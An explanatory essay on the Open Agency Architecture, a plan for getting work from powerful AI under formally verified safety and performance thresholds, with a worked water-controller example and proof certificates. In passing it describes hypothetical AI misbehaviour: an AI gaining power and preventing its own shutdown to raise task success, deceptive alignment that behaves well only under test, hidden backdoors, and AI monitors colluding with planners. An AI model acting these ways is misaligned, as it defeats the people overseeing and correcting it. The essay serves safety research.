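# Safety and performance thresholds in the Open Agency Architecture

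## What the Open Agency Architecture is

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a plan for getting useful work out of very capable AI systems without having to trust them. David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed it in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. People and AI assistants together write a formal description of how the world works. A powerful AI then searches within that description for a way of acting in the real world, but its proposal can't be carried out until a small, trusted program has checked a proof about what it would do. People set two thresholds in advance. The safety threshold is the largest chance of serious harm they will accept, and the performance threshold is the level of success at the task that they consider good enough. A proposal that meets both can go ahead, and the AI gets no extra reward for exceeding the performance threshold.

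Dalrymple offered the 2022 post as a first pass. In March 2024 he added a note at the top calling it an early draft, "largely outdated" by *Safeguarded AI* (2024), his thesis for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He no longer uses "OAA" as a proper name, but he still considers the programme an open agency architecture.

### What the plan was for

Dalrymple asked how to build an AI that would help end "the acute risk period" ethically, without creating catastrophic risks of its own that would be worse than the status quo. The acute risk period is the time when somebody could build or misuse an AI and cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. For example, a small group might use AI to seize permanent control, or AI systems might acquire nearly all means of production through trades that each look innocent. Dalrymple accepted that any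 system strong enough to prevent such outcomes would itself be dangerous.

Dalrymple did not try to make the system share human values because, as he wrote in August 2023 in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, value is fragile and hard to specify. He proposed that the specification instead cover the absence of catastrophe and "maybe a handful of bounded constructive tasks like supplying clean water". The tasks are necessary because a system could satisfy the prohibitions alone by doing nothing. In comments on LessWrong, he said this was the most likely way for the approach to fail.

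*Safety First*, Chris Lakin's short explainer built mostly from Dalrymple's words, describes the plan as a bet that avoiding disaster can be separated from getting everything people want. If so, the first goal can be met while work on the second continues. Dalrymple called the plan a compromise, or for optimists a contingency plan, motivated by short timelines and slow theoretical progress. He also conceded that it would "route around the central problem" of alignment, if that problem means building a system to which humanity would happily defer forever.

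### Drexler's agencies

The name and many of the high-level ideas come from Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler had already questioned the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal. *The Open Agency Model* suggests picturing an organisation instead. Building a factory or developing a drug involves exploratory planning, strategic decisions, execution and auditing, and people divide this work rather than leaving it all to one person whose reasoning nobody else can see. Drexler proposed the same division for AI. Several generative models propose plans and other models criticise them. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors check the results and guide revisions.

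Drexler describes the architecture as a set of roles and says that arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of them. Safety is supposed to come from how the roles relate. A planner receives its goal as a prompt, so it has no standing goal to defend, and it must write its plan in a form the next system can act on.

Critics and monitors can still make mistakes or collude with the planner. Dalrymple found Drexler's arguments against collusion convincing for large, carefully designed ensembles, but he expected that two superintelligent systems set against each other would almost certainly collude. So he added a formal world-model, a formal specification, and a proof that connects the plan to both. This safeguard does not depend on any AI in the arrangement behaving well. When he uses powerful AI to search for proofs, he restricts it to algorithms in which its suggestions can speed up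 the answer but cannot make it wrong.

### From world-model to deployed policy

At the top level, Dalrymple separates three activities that a single trained agent would combine: describing the world and what people want from it, planning from that description, and acting in real time. He takes as his precedent MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learns a model of a game and plans with it.

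The work starts with the world-model, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines as a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. AI "modellers" draft it from scientific data and human ideas, and people review the drafts much as programmers review each other's code. In April 2023 Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published a plain-language account, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Dalrymple proofread. They compare the finished model to a cross between Google Earth and a pair of video games, with people checking it line by line. The model would cover everything from quantum chemistry upwards, at whatever scale the situation calls for. If a robot is running a chemistry experiment in a room, the model has to include the chemistry because the room might explode. In other situations, it can usually ignore molecules.

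The plan leaves out anything the modellers learn that people cannot understand. Dalrymple thought this restriction was acceptable for world-models but unworkable for policies. Go illustrates the difference, since anyone can learn the rules but the best play is beyond human understanding.

A second group of AI services, the "elicitors", helps people write down what they want in the language of the world-model. These statements describe trajectories, meaning the whole course of events and actions rather than just the final outcome. Some elicitors work adversarially, looking for trajectories that satisfy everything written so far but that people would hate. Some modellers similarly look for trajectories that the world-model permits but that would astonish anyone who knows the subject.

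Nobody can put an exact probability on everything in such a model, so Dalrymple uses credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on a wedding day, another gives 60%, and nobody can say which is right. The credal set includes every probability of rain from 20% to 60%. If the marquee leaks on one rainy day in twenty, the chance of wet guests is between 1% and 3%, and a guarantee has to use the 3% figure. Dalrymple calls this kind of reasoning "infra-Bayesian", after a theory that Vanessa Kosoy helped to develop. The method handles uncertainties that people can identify but not quantify, though Kolly and Segerie concede that it doesn't cover possibilities nobody has thought of.

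Next, an AI uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) inside the world-model to search for a policy, a rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far. In the OAA, the policy would be a neural network. During the search, a simulator plays out ways the current policy could go wrong, with formal guarantees on how bad these failures can get.

The policy must come with a proof certificate, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, combined with a world-model, meets its specification. Like a completed sudoku, the certificate may take a long time to produce but can be checked quickly, regardless of who produced it. The AI that finds the proof therefore doesn't need to be trusted. The checker must be sound, and Dalrymple wanted people to formally verify it as well.

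After the proof, stakeholders read reports on the proposed policy and on what the model predicts without it, then vote on whether to deploy the policy. A bargaining procedure has already combined their differing preferences. Kolly and Segerie add ordinary AI safety tools at this stage, such as trying to provoke the policy into misbehaving.

Once deployed, the top-level policy works at a high level of abstraction and hands detailed jobs to narrow policies with very short lifetimes. All of these policies run on timers, but the length of the timers is less settled than the rest of the design. For the top-level policy, Dalrymple's post suggests "some number of decades", while Kolly and Segerie give a week as their example, and a minute for the narrow policies. If the top-level policy runs for only a week, people can then delete it and start again with a better specification, so much less depends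 on the first specification than if it runs for decades.

### The four hypotheses

Dalrymple based the plan on four hypotheses, all of which he thought quite plausible. He also claimed that if one proved false, people would find out before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe.

The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that people can build a predictive world-model that covers what matters broadly and accurately enough to end the acute risk period, and can understand it as well as they understand existing science. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple agreed that building the model would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A reader who later reviewed their article found that comparison "very implausible" and doubted that the approach could deliver even a provably safe robot factory.

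The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is about the specification. It is the claim that there is a set of features of trajectories, simple enough for people to understand, such that keeping violations close to zero makes humanity's survival highly probable, and that some policy can keep them there. Dalrymple compares this to hearing safety, since a person who knows nothing about music can still be confident that their hearing is safe while the sound stays below 80 decibels. He hoped to build the features out of "boundaries", formal descriptions of where one living thing or group ends and the rest of the world begins. Such a specification would guard people against violence and pandemics, but it would probably not let the system cure cancer, which happens inside the boundary. Kolly and Segerie report that he was optimistic about specifications that would be good enough for a few weeks, but they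 thought it risky to rely on a partial one for decades, the period in his own post.

The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is that it could become practical, soon enough to matter, to train policies for which a formally verified algorithm can establish high-confidence bounds. Kolly and Segerie point to fast progress, with the best methods able to verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022. But checking policies that act over time worked only in simple environments. When a commenter objected that a realistic world has too many states to check, Dalrymple agreed that any method must group states together, and that this trades computing time against precision. He replied that the bounds would remain valid, and that the policy would stay in its box if they were too loose to justify confidence. He did not expect existing methods to scale well without powerful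 AI to guide the search for proofs.

The last of the four, the Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis, is that designers can limit an agent's goals in time, so that even a very capable agent has no reason to lock in its influence. One way is a reward that turns negative if the agent has not shut down by a deadline. Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of this thesis, but an agent unsure whether it has really shut down might want to keep some influence over the world past the deadline.

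His claim that failures would show up in time is most convincing for model checking, since a missing proof is hard to overlook. It is less convincing for the world-model, because if the modellers leave out an important mechanism, the checker can accept a valid proof about a model that doesn't quite match the real world.

### Why the search stops at good enough

Satisficing means setting an acceptable level and taking an option that reaches it, whereas maximizing means picking the option with the highest score. Most people satisfice when they look for a flat. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they lack the time and information to find the best option. The OAA uses satisficing for a different reason, which is that the score never exactly matches what people care about, and a powerful search makes the mismatch worse.

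Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow the same normal distribution centered on zero. Then, on average, half of any option's score is error. A search through a million options finds a higher score than a search through ten, but half of the gain is error. If large errors are more common than large true values, the highest scores are almost entirely error. A moderate search then finds good options that are slightly overrated, while an extreme search finds options whose scores are badly wrong.

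A person's approval is also such a measure. An AI that maximizes approval will eventually find outputs that fool the person giving it, so Dalrymple wanted to use human reactions to simulated outcomes only to spot safety properties that the specification had missed.

The problem remains even with a simpler measure. In Dalrymple's example, the goal has a yes-or-no answer and the AI maximizes the probability of "yes". Because the world is uncertain, the AI can always raise that probability a little by gaining power. An AI responsible for a town's water might raise the chance of uninterrupted supply from 99% to 99.9% by stockpiling every spare pump in the region, then raise it further by making sure nobody can switch the AI off. Scoring only the final state of the world doesn't help either, because any means of reaching that state may then be acceptable, so his specifications apply to whole trajectories.

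An AI that stops at 99% has much less reason to do any of this, but it could still reach its target in a harmful way. Dalrymple's plan therefore calls for a separate proof about harm, however well the policy does its job.

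## The rule a policy has to pass

The two thresholds combine into a single rule. Let ε (epsilon) stand for the safety threshold and τ (tau) for the performance threshold. A policy passes if, for every probability distribution in the credal set,

- the probability that the trajectory violates the safety specification is at most ε, and
- the probability that the task succeeds is at least τ.

As with the wedding forecasts, the worst case counts, but a different forecast can be the worst case for each threshold. Suppose the policy controls a town's water, and the credal set contains a dry forecast and a wet one. An uninterrupted supply is least likely under the dry forecast, so the policy has to meet the performance threshold under that forecast. A flood is most likely under the wet forecast, so the policy has to meet the safety threshold under that one.

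Two numbers then sum up each policy. Its harm bound is the highest probability of a violation under any distribution in the set, or in practice whatever upper limit the proof establishes. Its performance is the lowest probability of success under any of them. Both numbers cover a fixed period, so if ε is 0.0001 for one month, ten years of monthly runs could add up to a 1.2% chance of harm.

### Maximizing, with and without a safety limit

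Two more familiar rules use the same numbers. Plain maximization selects the policy with the highest performance, regardless of its harm bound. Constrained maximization selects the policy with the highest performance among those whose harm bound is at most ε. The threshold rule keeps this safety limit but accepts every remaining policy whose performance is at least τ, without ranking them. Maximization normally selects one policy, whereas any number can pass the threshold rule, including none.

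Researchers who verify automated systems treat finding a policy that passes the threshold rule and constrained maximization as separate problems. They often work with a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) uses the term "achievability query" for checking whether any policy can meet a whole list of thresholds at once, which is the kind of problem the threshold rule poses. It uses "numerical query" for maximizing or minimizing one quantity while the others stay within their limits, as in constrained maximization.

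The difference is easier to see on a graph where each policy is a point, with harm on one axis and performance on the other. In a Markov decision process, the points that policies can reach form a convex polygon, because a policy can choose randomly between two others at the start, which puts it on the line between them. The answer to a numerical query lies on the edge of this polygon, at the highest performance available within the safety limit. Any point that meets the thresholds answers an achievability query, even if it lies well inside the edge.

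Answering an achievability query can still take a lot of optimizing. The algorithm in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012) solves a series of optimization problems. Each solution gives a point on the Pareto curve, the part of the edge where one quantity can improve only if another gets worse, and the search ends once these points show whether the thresholds are achievable. So the threshold rule limits which policies people accept, but it doesn't stop a search from visiting extreme ones.

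*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) deals with checkable proofs for queries of this kind, including proofs that every policy breaks at least one threshold. With such a proof, whoever sets the thresholds would know to loosen one or drop the task instead of searching for longer.

### Five policies for a water supply

Suppose a town wants a controller that keeps its water running for a month. The task succeeds if no household loses its supply. The safety specification covers events such as contaminated water and flooded homes. The town sets ε at 0.0001, which is one month in 10,000, and τ at 0.98, which allows the supply to fail in one month out of 50. The five policies and their numbers are invented.

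| Policy | What it does | Harm bound | Performance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 0 | 0.90 | Fails on performance |
| B | Modest scheduling of the pumps | 0.00005 | 0.985 | Passes |
| C | Aggressive scheduling of the pumps | 0.0004 | 0.992 | Fails on safety |
| D | Takes over the regional power supply | 0.00008 | 0.9999 | Passes |
| E | The smallest change that works | 0.00009 | 0.981 | Passes |

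Policy A leaves the town with its existing equipment, which gets through nine months in ten. Its harm bound is exactly zero because the specification never counts doing nothing as harmful. The sample specification in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis counts a person as harmed only if they would have escaped harm had the AI done nothing.

Policy C shows why the rule covers every distribution in the credal set. Suppose its harm bound of 0.0004 comes from a drought forecast, and its chance of harm under a normal forecast is only 0.00001. A planner who gave the drought a one-in-ten chance would get a weighted average of about 0.00005 and accept C. Under the threshold rule, failing on the drought forecast is enough to reject C.

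Plain maximization picks D, and so does constrained maximization, because the safety limit removes C but not D. Without D, plain maximization would pick C and constrained maximization would pick B. The limit guards only against dangers that the town has written into its specification. The specification doesn't cover who controls the power supply, so taking it over doesn't count against D.

The threshold rule also accepts D, but D is no longer chosen automatically, because B and E are equally acceptable. Choosing among the three requires a further criterion.

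A reader commenting on Dalrymple's 2022 post summarized the plan with a single threshold, using a stock thought experiment in which an AI must put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate. In the reader's version, people need a proof that the policy does this, and has no other large-scale effect, with fairly high probability under all the models at once. This formula is the reader's and not Dalrymple's, but it is the closest that discussion comes to covering both success and safety in one formula.

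A single threshold works badly for the water supply when "no violation of the safety specification" replaces "no other effect". A threshold of 0.98 would pass a policy that contaminates the water one month in 50 but otherwise does everything right. Raising it to 0.9999 would exclude that policy, but also B and E, whose only fault is that the water sometimes runs out. Only D could still pass. With two thresholds, the town can be strict about harm while tolerating more ordinary failures. The reader's original wording would have excluded D too, but someone would have to define "no other effect" for a controller that has to run pumps and use electricity.

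### What Dalrymple wrote

The two-threshold rule is a reconstruction from several passages, which support its safety part better than its performance part. Dalrymple does not write the rule out in his 2022 and 2023 posts or in the main text of the 2024 thesis.

The earliest version of the rule is in a comment under the December 2022 post. Dalrymple proposed finding a formal property, which he called Q, that would limit some of the most important bad things and secure a "baseline minimum of good things", such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. He compared Q to the law, which he credited with reducing harm by drawing increasingly formal lines around what counts as definitely bad. Q contains both halves of the rule, and a policy either satisfies it or doesn't. But he gave no numbers, and a minimum standard of living is different from success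 at a task assigned to the AI.

Other parts of the same post are less like satisficing. Dalrymple wanted reinforcement learning to find policies that perform well under various weightings of people's preferences. A "bargaining solver" would then select a Pareto-optimal one, meaning no alternative is better for one stakeholder without being worse for another.

Kolly and Segerie's April 2023 account, which has an annex largely written by Dalrymple, introduces probabilities. Its certificate proves that the policy respects every "desideratum", their word for a formal requirement, with a probability inside a given interval. Most desiderata forbid something, but some describe the task itself, so one certificate could cover both harm and performance. Their notation gives each desideratum a score, though they mention that Dalrymple agreed a list of pairs would be more natural. If each pair matches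 a requirement with its own figure, people could demand 99.99% for a prohibition and 98% for a task, but Kolly and Segerie don't go that far. They also set a rough performance threshold, since model checking starts only once the policy's performance is "adequate", a word they don't define.

Dalrymple came closest to stating the whole rule in August 2023. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he proposed keeping superintelligent capabilities in a box and extracting only plans that "solve bounded tasks for finite time horizons and verifiably satisfy safety criteria". He requires both but gives no threshold for either, and "verifiably" applies only to the safety criteria.

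The 2024 thesis is more exact about safety. Dalrymple wants AI models to help write quantitative specifications of safety criteria "(as well as of task success)". His general form for a certificate puts a lower and an upper limit on the probability of an outcome. This form can express both thresholds, with the probability of harm between 0 and ε and the probability of success between τ and 1. But his deployment condition covers only harm. People deploy the system if, for every plausible starting condition, the probability of an unsafe trajectory is at most p%.

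*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Dalrymple wrote with 16 others, also defines its guarantee without a separate performance threshold. It uses "safety" broadly, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, so a task could count as one of them. In the rewritten programme thesis of May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann still gives as an example of a specification an upper bound on harm relative to doing nothing.

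### The cap at 98%

The main evidence for a numerical performance threshold is a single line in *A list of core AI safety problems*. Dalrymple describes a search for a plan that "actually maximizes the score function", but adds that the score should be "capped at a reasonable probability, e.g. 98%". Any plan that reaches the cap therefore maximizes the score.

The capped score is the policy's performance or τ, whichever is smaller. In the water example, B's 0.985, D's 0.9999 and E's 0.981 all become 0.98. No policy can score higher than τ, so every safe policy that performs at τ or better maximizes the capped score. C also performs that well, but the safety limit excludes it. As long as at least one safe policy reaches τ, maximizing the capped score within the safety limit allows exactly the same policies as satisficing does.

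The cap has to apply to the probability of success. Capping each month's score would do nothing, because a successful month already scores 1 and a failed one 0. The average of those scores is the probability of success, which a controller can keep raising from 0.98 towards 1. Dalrymple therefore wanted a cap even when the performance measure has only two values.

Capped maximization and satisficing differ when no safe policy reaches the cap. Suppose a severe drought limits every safe policy to a score of at most 0.96. Under satisficing, no policy passes, and the town has to lower τ or manage without the controller. A search that maximizes the capped score still ranks 0.96 above 0.95, so it optimizes as hard as it would without a cap. A policy trained on a capped score therefore still needs a pass-or-fail test at the end, and the cap gives no protection if it is set higher than safe policies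 can reach.

When several safe policies reach the cap, the score treats D as no worse than B. The reader who proposed the strawberry formula had hoped for more, arguing that if credal sets work as Dalrymple expects, there should be a small toy example in which the only policies that pass optimize in some new, milder way that isn't satisficing either. According to the reader, Dalrymple seemed to agree that this was possible and had it on his list of things to demonstrate. In August 2023 Dalrymple also wanted the score to penalize divergence from the status quo trajectory, which would separate B from D even though both reach the cap.

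It is unclear which of the two thresholds the 98% belongs to. Dalrymple's only example of a yes-or-no measure is whether a catastrophe occurred. If 98% were the required chance that the policy causes no catastrophe, a policy with a 2% chance of causing one would get full marks. That risk is 200 times the limit of 0.0001 in his 2024 sample specification, so he is unlikely to have meant this.

The 98% makes more sense as a performance threshold. Dalrymple capped it because of the incentive to gain power, which is a problem with how an AI pursues a goal. In the OAA, preventing catastrophe was itself the goal, since the plan was meant to end the acute risk period. The task could therefore be to get through a period with no catastrophe from any source, including other people's AI systems, while the safety specification covers only harm that the policy itself causes. A single policy could then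 need at least a 98% chance that no catastrophe happens and at most a 0.01% chance that it causes harm itself. Dalrymple does not draw this distinction in the August 2023 list, but he had used something like it in a footnote to the 2022 post, where he proposed that for an initial period after deployment, the score should count only the effects of the agent's own actions.

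## The safety threshold and how it is proved

The safety threshold guards against a policy that behaves well wherever people have tested it and then causes a catastrophe somewhere else. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple attributes this danger to checking a property in only some of the world's possible states. Only an argument that covers every state can rule out failure in the untested ones. The threshold, ε, is the amount of risk allowed to remain after such an argument.

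A policy could come to fail like this in several ways. During training it might pick up a goal that matches the intended one only under familiar conditions. Somebody might plant a backdoor, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes can be cryptographically hard to find without knowing its trigger. Or the policy might recognise details that appear only in tests and behave well until the tests are over, which researchers call deceptive alignment. A bound on harm covers all of these because it concerns what the policy does, so people must be able to describe the failure but don't need to know its cause.

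Dalrymple, commenting on LessWrong as davidad, gave the example of VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. In a 2022 competition, verification programs proved that small changes to certain pictures could not alter its answer. The programs needed access to the weights, but nobody had to understand how the network recognises a picture.

### Testing compared with a bound

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple compares three rules for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. In an evaluation, testers ask the system a fixed set of questions and deploy it if at most p% of the sampled answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, and the developers deploy the system if nobody finds a problem. He prefers a third rule, which requires the probability of an unsafe trajectory to be at most p% for each of an infinite family of plausible starting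 conditions.

The bound applies to each condition separately, unlike an evaluation, which averages over its questions. Suppose a town's water controller floods homes in one of a million possible starting conditions, the one where a particular valve is stuck open. Evaluators who try a thousand conditions at random have a 99.9% chance of missing it, in which case they would report a failure rate of zero. The controller still fails the preferred rule, because the probability of harm in that condition is 100%.

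Red-teamers look for such conditions on purpose, so they may do better, but they can't try everything. Users also build programs that call a model repeatedly and feed its answers back to it, which multiplies the conditions a tester would have to cover. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users still got around its precautions within a day of its release.

Small thresholds also need a huge number of trials, even when the tests resemble real life perfectly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and infers that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This inference is a little generous, because a car that fails once every million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. For 95% confidence, the car would have to drive about three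 million miles without one. A town that wanted to establish an ε of 0.0001 per month by trial with the same confidence would need about 30,000 months without harm, or 2,500 years. A simulator could run those months quickly, but then the town would be relying on a model of the world, just as it would with a proof. It would also have to choose a single probability distribution for the simulated droughts and storms.

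*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verification methods from 0 to 10, with ad hoc tests at level 1 and automated red-teaming at level 4. Methods at levels 6 and 7 would eventually cover every possible input if they ran forever. At level 8, people also know how much a finite run has left uncovered. Methods at level 9 produce a sound bound, a figure that the true probability of failure in the model never exceeds. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. The paper counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

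A later edition of Dalrymple's thesis also accepts level 7, where an estimate is certain to be right only in the limit, provided the method includes adversarial training. This weakens the threshold, because a level 7 method might estimate the probability of harm at 0.00008 when it is 0.0002, and the town could not tell how far off the estimate was.

Even a sound bound only limits the probability of catastrophe, because nobody will ever know enough about the world to rule out every unlucky coincidence that could cause one. If ε were zero, one conceivable combination of a burst main, a power cut and a storm would be enough to reject a controller, and in practice the town could deploy only policy A, which does nothing. Engineers already accept small failure rates. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below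 0.4% per decade.

### The harm specification, piece by piece

The 2024 thesis contains one worked example of a safety specification. Written slightly more simply than in the original, it is:

E_ω [ some person v comes to harm when the AI acts, and v does not come to harm when the AI does nothing ] < 10⁻⁴

The symbol ω stands for one complete set of outcomes for everything the model leaves to chance, such as the weather, breakdowns and the times when people turn on their taps. For each ω, the model runs once with the AI controller and once with the AI doing nothing. An ω counts as 1, a violation, if anybody comes to harm in the first run but not in the second, and as 0 otherwise. E_ω is the average over all the possibilities, so it gives the probability of a violation. Dalrymple offers the limit of 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000, only as an illustration.

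Both runs use the same ω, which makes the specification stricter than a comparison of accident rates. Suppose storms flood the north side of the town in 1% of months if the AI does nothing, and a controller diverts the water so that the same storms flood the south side instead. The town floods equally often either way, but the people on the south side would have stayed dry if the AI had done nothing, so the probability of a violation is 1%, a hundred times the limit. A month would still count as a violation if the controller spared a thousand homes in the north and flooded one in the south.

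The specification doesn't cover harm that the AI merely fails to prevent. It also excludes people who would have come to harm anyway, even if the AI makes their injuries worse, unless the definition of harm distinguishes degrees of injury. Harming one person counts as the same violation as harming ten thousand.

The same ε is much stricter for a national system than for a local one, because it limits the chance that anyone is harmed. If harm struck people independently, keeping the chance of any victim in a town of 10,000 below one in 10,000 would limit each resident's risk to about one in 100 million. A system serving 60 million people would have to keep each person's risk 6,000 times lower than that to meet the same threshold.

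Most of the difficulty is in defining "harm". This is manageable for some systems. Nobody can write down exactly what it takes for a car's camera to recognise a pedestrian, but engineers can specify that the car must not hit one. A water company can use legal limits on lead. Harm is harder to define for a chatbot that gives advice, because it depends on countless facts about the person who follows the advice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers requiring instead that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but this would need a reliable way of reading an AI's beliefs. A powerful search can exploit simple substitutes for harm, as it can any other imperfect score.

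The example averages over a single distribution of ω, but the OAA's safety threshold has to hold for every distribution in the credal set. A proof also has to follow the two runs side by side, which can make the problem much bigger. A model with a thousand states, for example, has up to a million pairs of states.

### A finite model of a reservoir

A reservoir has infinitely many possible states, because the water can stand at any level. No program can check them one at a time, so verification tools often group them into a finite number of cells. The result can be an interval Markov decision process, in which each move between cells has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Dalrymple pointed to this technique in the comments under *A list of core AI safety problems*.

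Suppose flooding is the only harm policy B can cause, and the water level is divided into three cells: normal, high and flooding. After a normal day, the chance that the next day is high is at most 1 in 60. After a high day, B always brings the level back to normal unless the reservoir floods first. The chance of a flood depends on the exact water level, ranging from 0.00002 at the bottom of the high cell to 0.00022 at the top.

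The finite model doesn't record where in the cell the water stands, so the checker must use the worst-case probability, 0.00022, for every high day. A 30-day month has on average at most 30 × 1/60 = 0.5 high days, so the chance of a flood is at most 0.5 × 0.00022 = 0.00011.

For larger models, a program works backwards from the end of the period. Let W₀(s) be 1 if cell s is a flood and 0 if it isn't. Then, for every cell that isn't a flood,

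W_{k+1}(s) = the largest possible value of Σ p(s′) W_k(s′),

where the sum runs over the cells s′ that could come next, and p can be any set of probabilities within the allowed ranges. For a flood cell, W stays at 1. W₃₀ then gives the worst-case chance of a flood within 30 days from each starting cell.

This works only if the grouping is sound, meaning that every move in the detailed model corresponds to a move in the finite one. The finite model then includes everything that could happen, and perhaps some things that couldn't, so its errors can only make the policy look more dangerous than it is.

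The ranges can also represent ignorance. If two engineers disagree about how fast the reservoir leaks, the range can include both of their figures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends something similar for human behaviour: the model lists a set of possible behaviours rather than predicting what each person will do, and the proof has to hold for all of them. People can still read and audit such a model, but the proof has to allow for unlikely possibilities, such as every household in town running a bath at three in the morning.

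### Certificates and the program that checks them

A certificate can replace this calculation with a function that gives every state a risk score. For an ε of 0.0001, the score has to meet four conditions:

- It is never negative.
- It is at most 1 in every permitted starting state.
- It is at least 10,000, or 1/ε, in every unsafe state.
- Under the policy, the expected score at the next step is never higher than the current score.

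If all four hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most one in 10,000. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only games whose odds are never in their favour. On average, they can't end up with more than £1. If they had a better than one in 10,000 chance of reaching £10,000 and stopping there, their average would be more than £1. Mathematicians call a score that behaves like the gambler's money a supermartingale.

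A reach-avoid supermartingale, one of the kinds of certificate on Dalrymple's list, adds a target that the system is supposed to reach. Until the system gets there, the expected score has to fall by at least a fixed amount at every step, so the system can't wander forever. The certificate then gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target without passing through an unsafe state. Because this single figure combines success and safety, a town that wanted 98% for the task and 99.99% for safety would need a second, stricter certificate for safety alone.

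Nobody can write such a score by hand for a complicated system, but a neural network can learn one, called a neural certificate. In the 2026 rewrite of the programme thesis, Ammann describes neural certificates as promising for systems where an exact proof may be infeasible, such as a neural network controlling a power grid.

A learned score might meet the conditions at every training point but fail somewhere in between. One way to check it is to divide the states into small cells, test a point in each, and use a known limit on how quickly the score can change to show that the conditions hold across the rest of the cell. If the check fails at a state, that state can be added to the training examples.

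According to a footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, people could write a program for checking formal proofs in a few hundred lines of code. They could then verify that program by hand in an interactive theorem prover such as Lean, so they wouldn't need a second checker for it. Level 9 is enough because people don't have to read the proof itself.

The checker accepts only proofs that a given policy meets a given specification in a given world-model. A commenter asked how the OAA would handle an AI that used clever arguments to convince people of something false. davidad replied that a proof of this kind contains nothing normative. People settle the normative questions earlier, while writing the specification, with help from AI systems no smarter than they are. A superintelligence can't use persuasion to get an invalid proof accepted by the checker.

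*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a way to train the AI that searches for proofs. Language models translate the mathematical literature into formal statements, a second system tries to prove them, and successful proofs improve both. The paper suggests that such a system would have little opportunity to seek power, since it would know hardly anything outside mathematics and computer science. That claim is harder to maintain when the theorem is about a power grid, because the formal world-model the system works from describes the outside world.

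Some practical problems remain even with a valid certificate. The program running in the water plant has to compute the same function as the network in the proof, and the 2024 thesis treats software that guarantees this as a stretch goal. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in their chips. Ammann adds that a regulator, or anyone else who didn't produce the proof, needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them.

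### Worst cases and slack

Policy C fails under the drought forecast, but it passes if a planner averages the two forecasts and gives the drought a weight of 10%, because the average is then 0.000049. C fails if the drought weight exceeds about 23%, the point at which the average reaches 0.0001. Someone who favours C therefore only has to argue for a low enough weight, and by assumption nobody can show which weight is right. The worst-case rule avoids this argument because it uses no weights.

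Any weighted average lies between the lowest and highest figures for the individual forecasts, so checking each forecast separately is enough. But adding a forecast to the set can raise the harm bound and never lower it. If the town includes a forecast of a drought worse than any in the past thousand years, it may have to reject every useful controller. The town no longer has to choose weights, but it does have to choose which forecasts to include, and people could argue about that too.

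Slack is a different source of caution. Suppose the water under policy B is usually near the bottom of the high cell, so that the chance of a flood after a high day averages only 0.0001. The true probability of harm over a month is then 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005, half the limit. But the proof with three cells shows only that the probability is at most 0.00011, which is above the limit. Because of this 0.00006 of slack, the town has to refuse a safe policy. Dalrymple calls this kind of failure "a flop rather than a foom", where "foom" is slang for an AI that rapidly improves itself beyond anyone's control.

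More computing can sometimes tighten the bound enough for the same policy to pass. Suppose the checker splits the high cell in half and finds that the chance of a flood is at most 0.00012 from the lower half and 0.00022 from the upper half. If at least nine in ten high days are in the lower half, the bound is 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.00012 + 0.1 × 0.00022) = 0.000065, and B passes.

Slack can also change which policy the town ends up with. Policy E's true probability of harm is 0.00009, almost twice B's. But E makes smaller changes, so its proof might be easier and have only 0.000005 of slack. E would then pass with a proven bound of 0.000095, while the safer B failed with 0.00011. This is likely to come up in practice, because the 2024 thesis calls for training policies to be easy to verify. That training makes flops less common, but it also favours easily verified policies whether or not they are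 the safest.

A flop is much better than a catastrophe, but it still has downsides. A town whose controllers all fail may raise ε or buy an uncertified controller elsewhere. For the OAA, a flop could mean that the acute risk period continues.

### Whether the proof can scale

The number of cells grows quickly as the model becomes more detailed. Dividing each of three quantities into ten ranges gives 1,000 cells, but doing the same for 20 quantities gives 10²⁰. A computer that checked a billion cells per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. A world-model for ending the acute risk period would include far more than 20 quantities.

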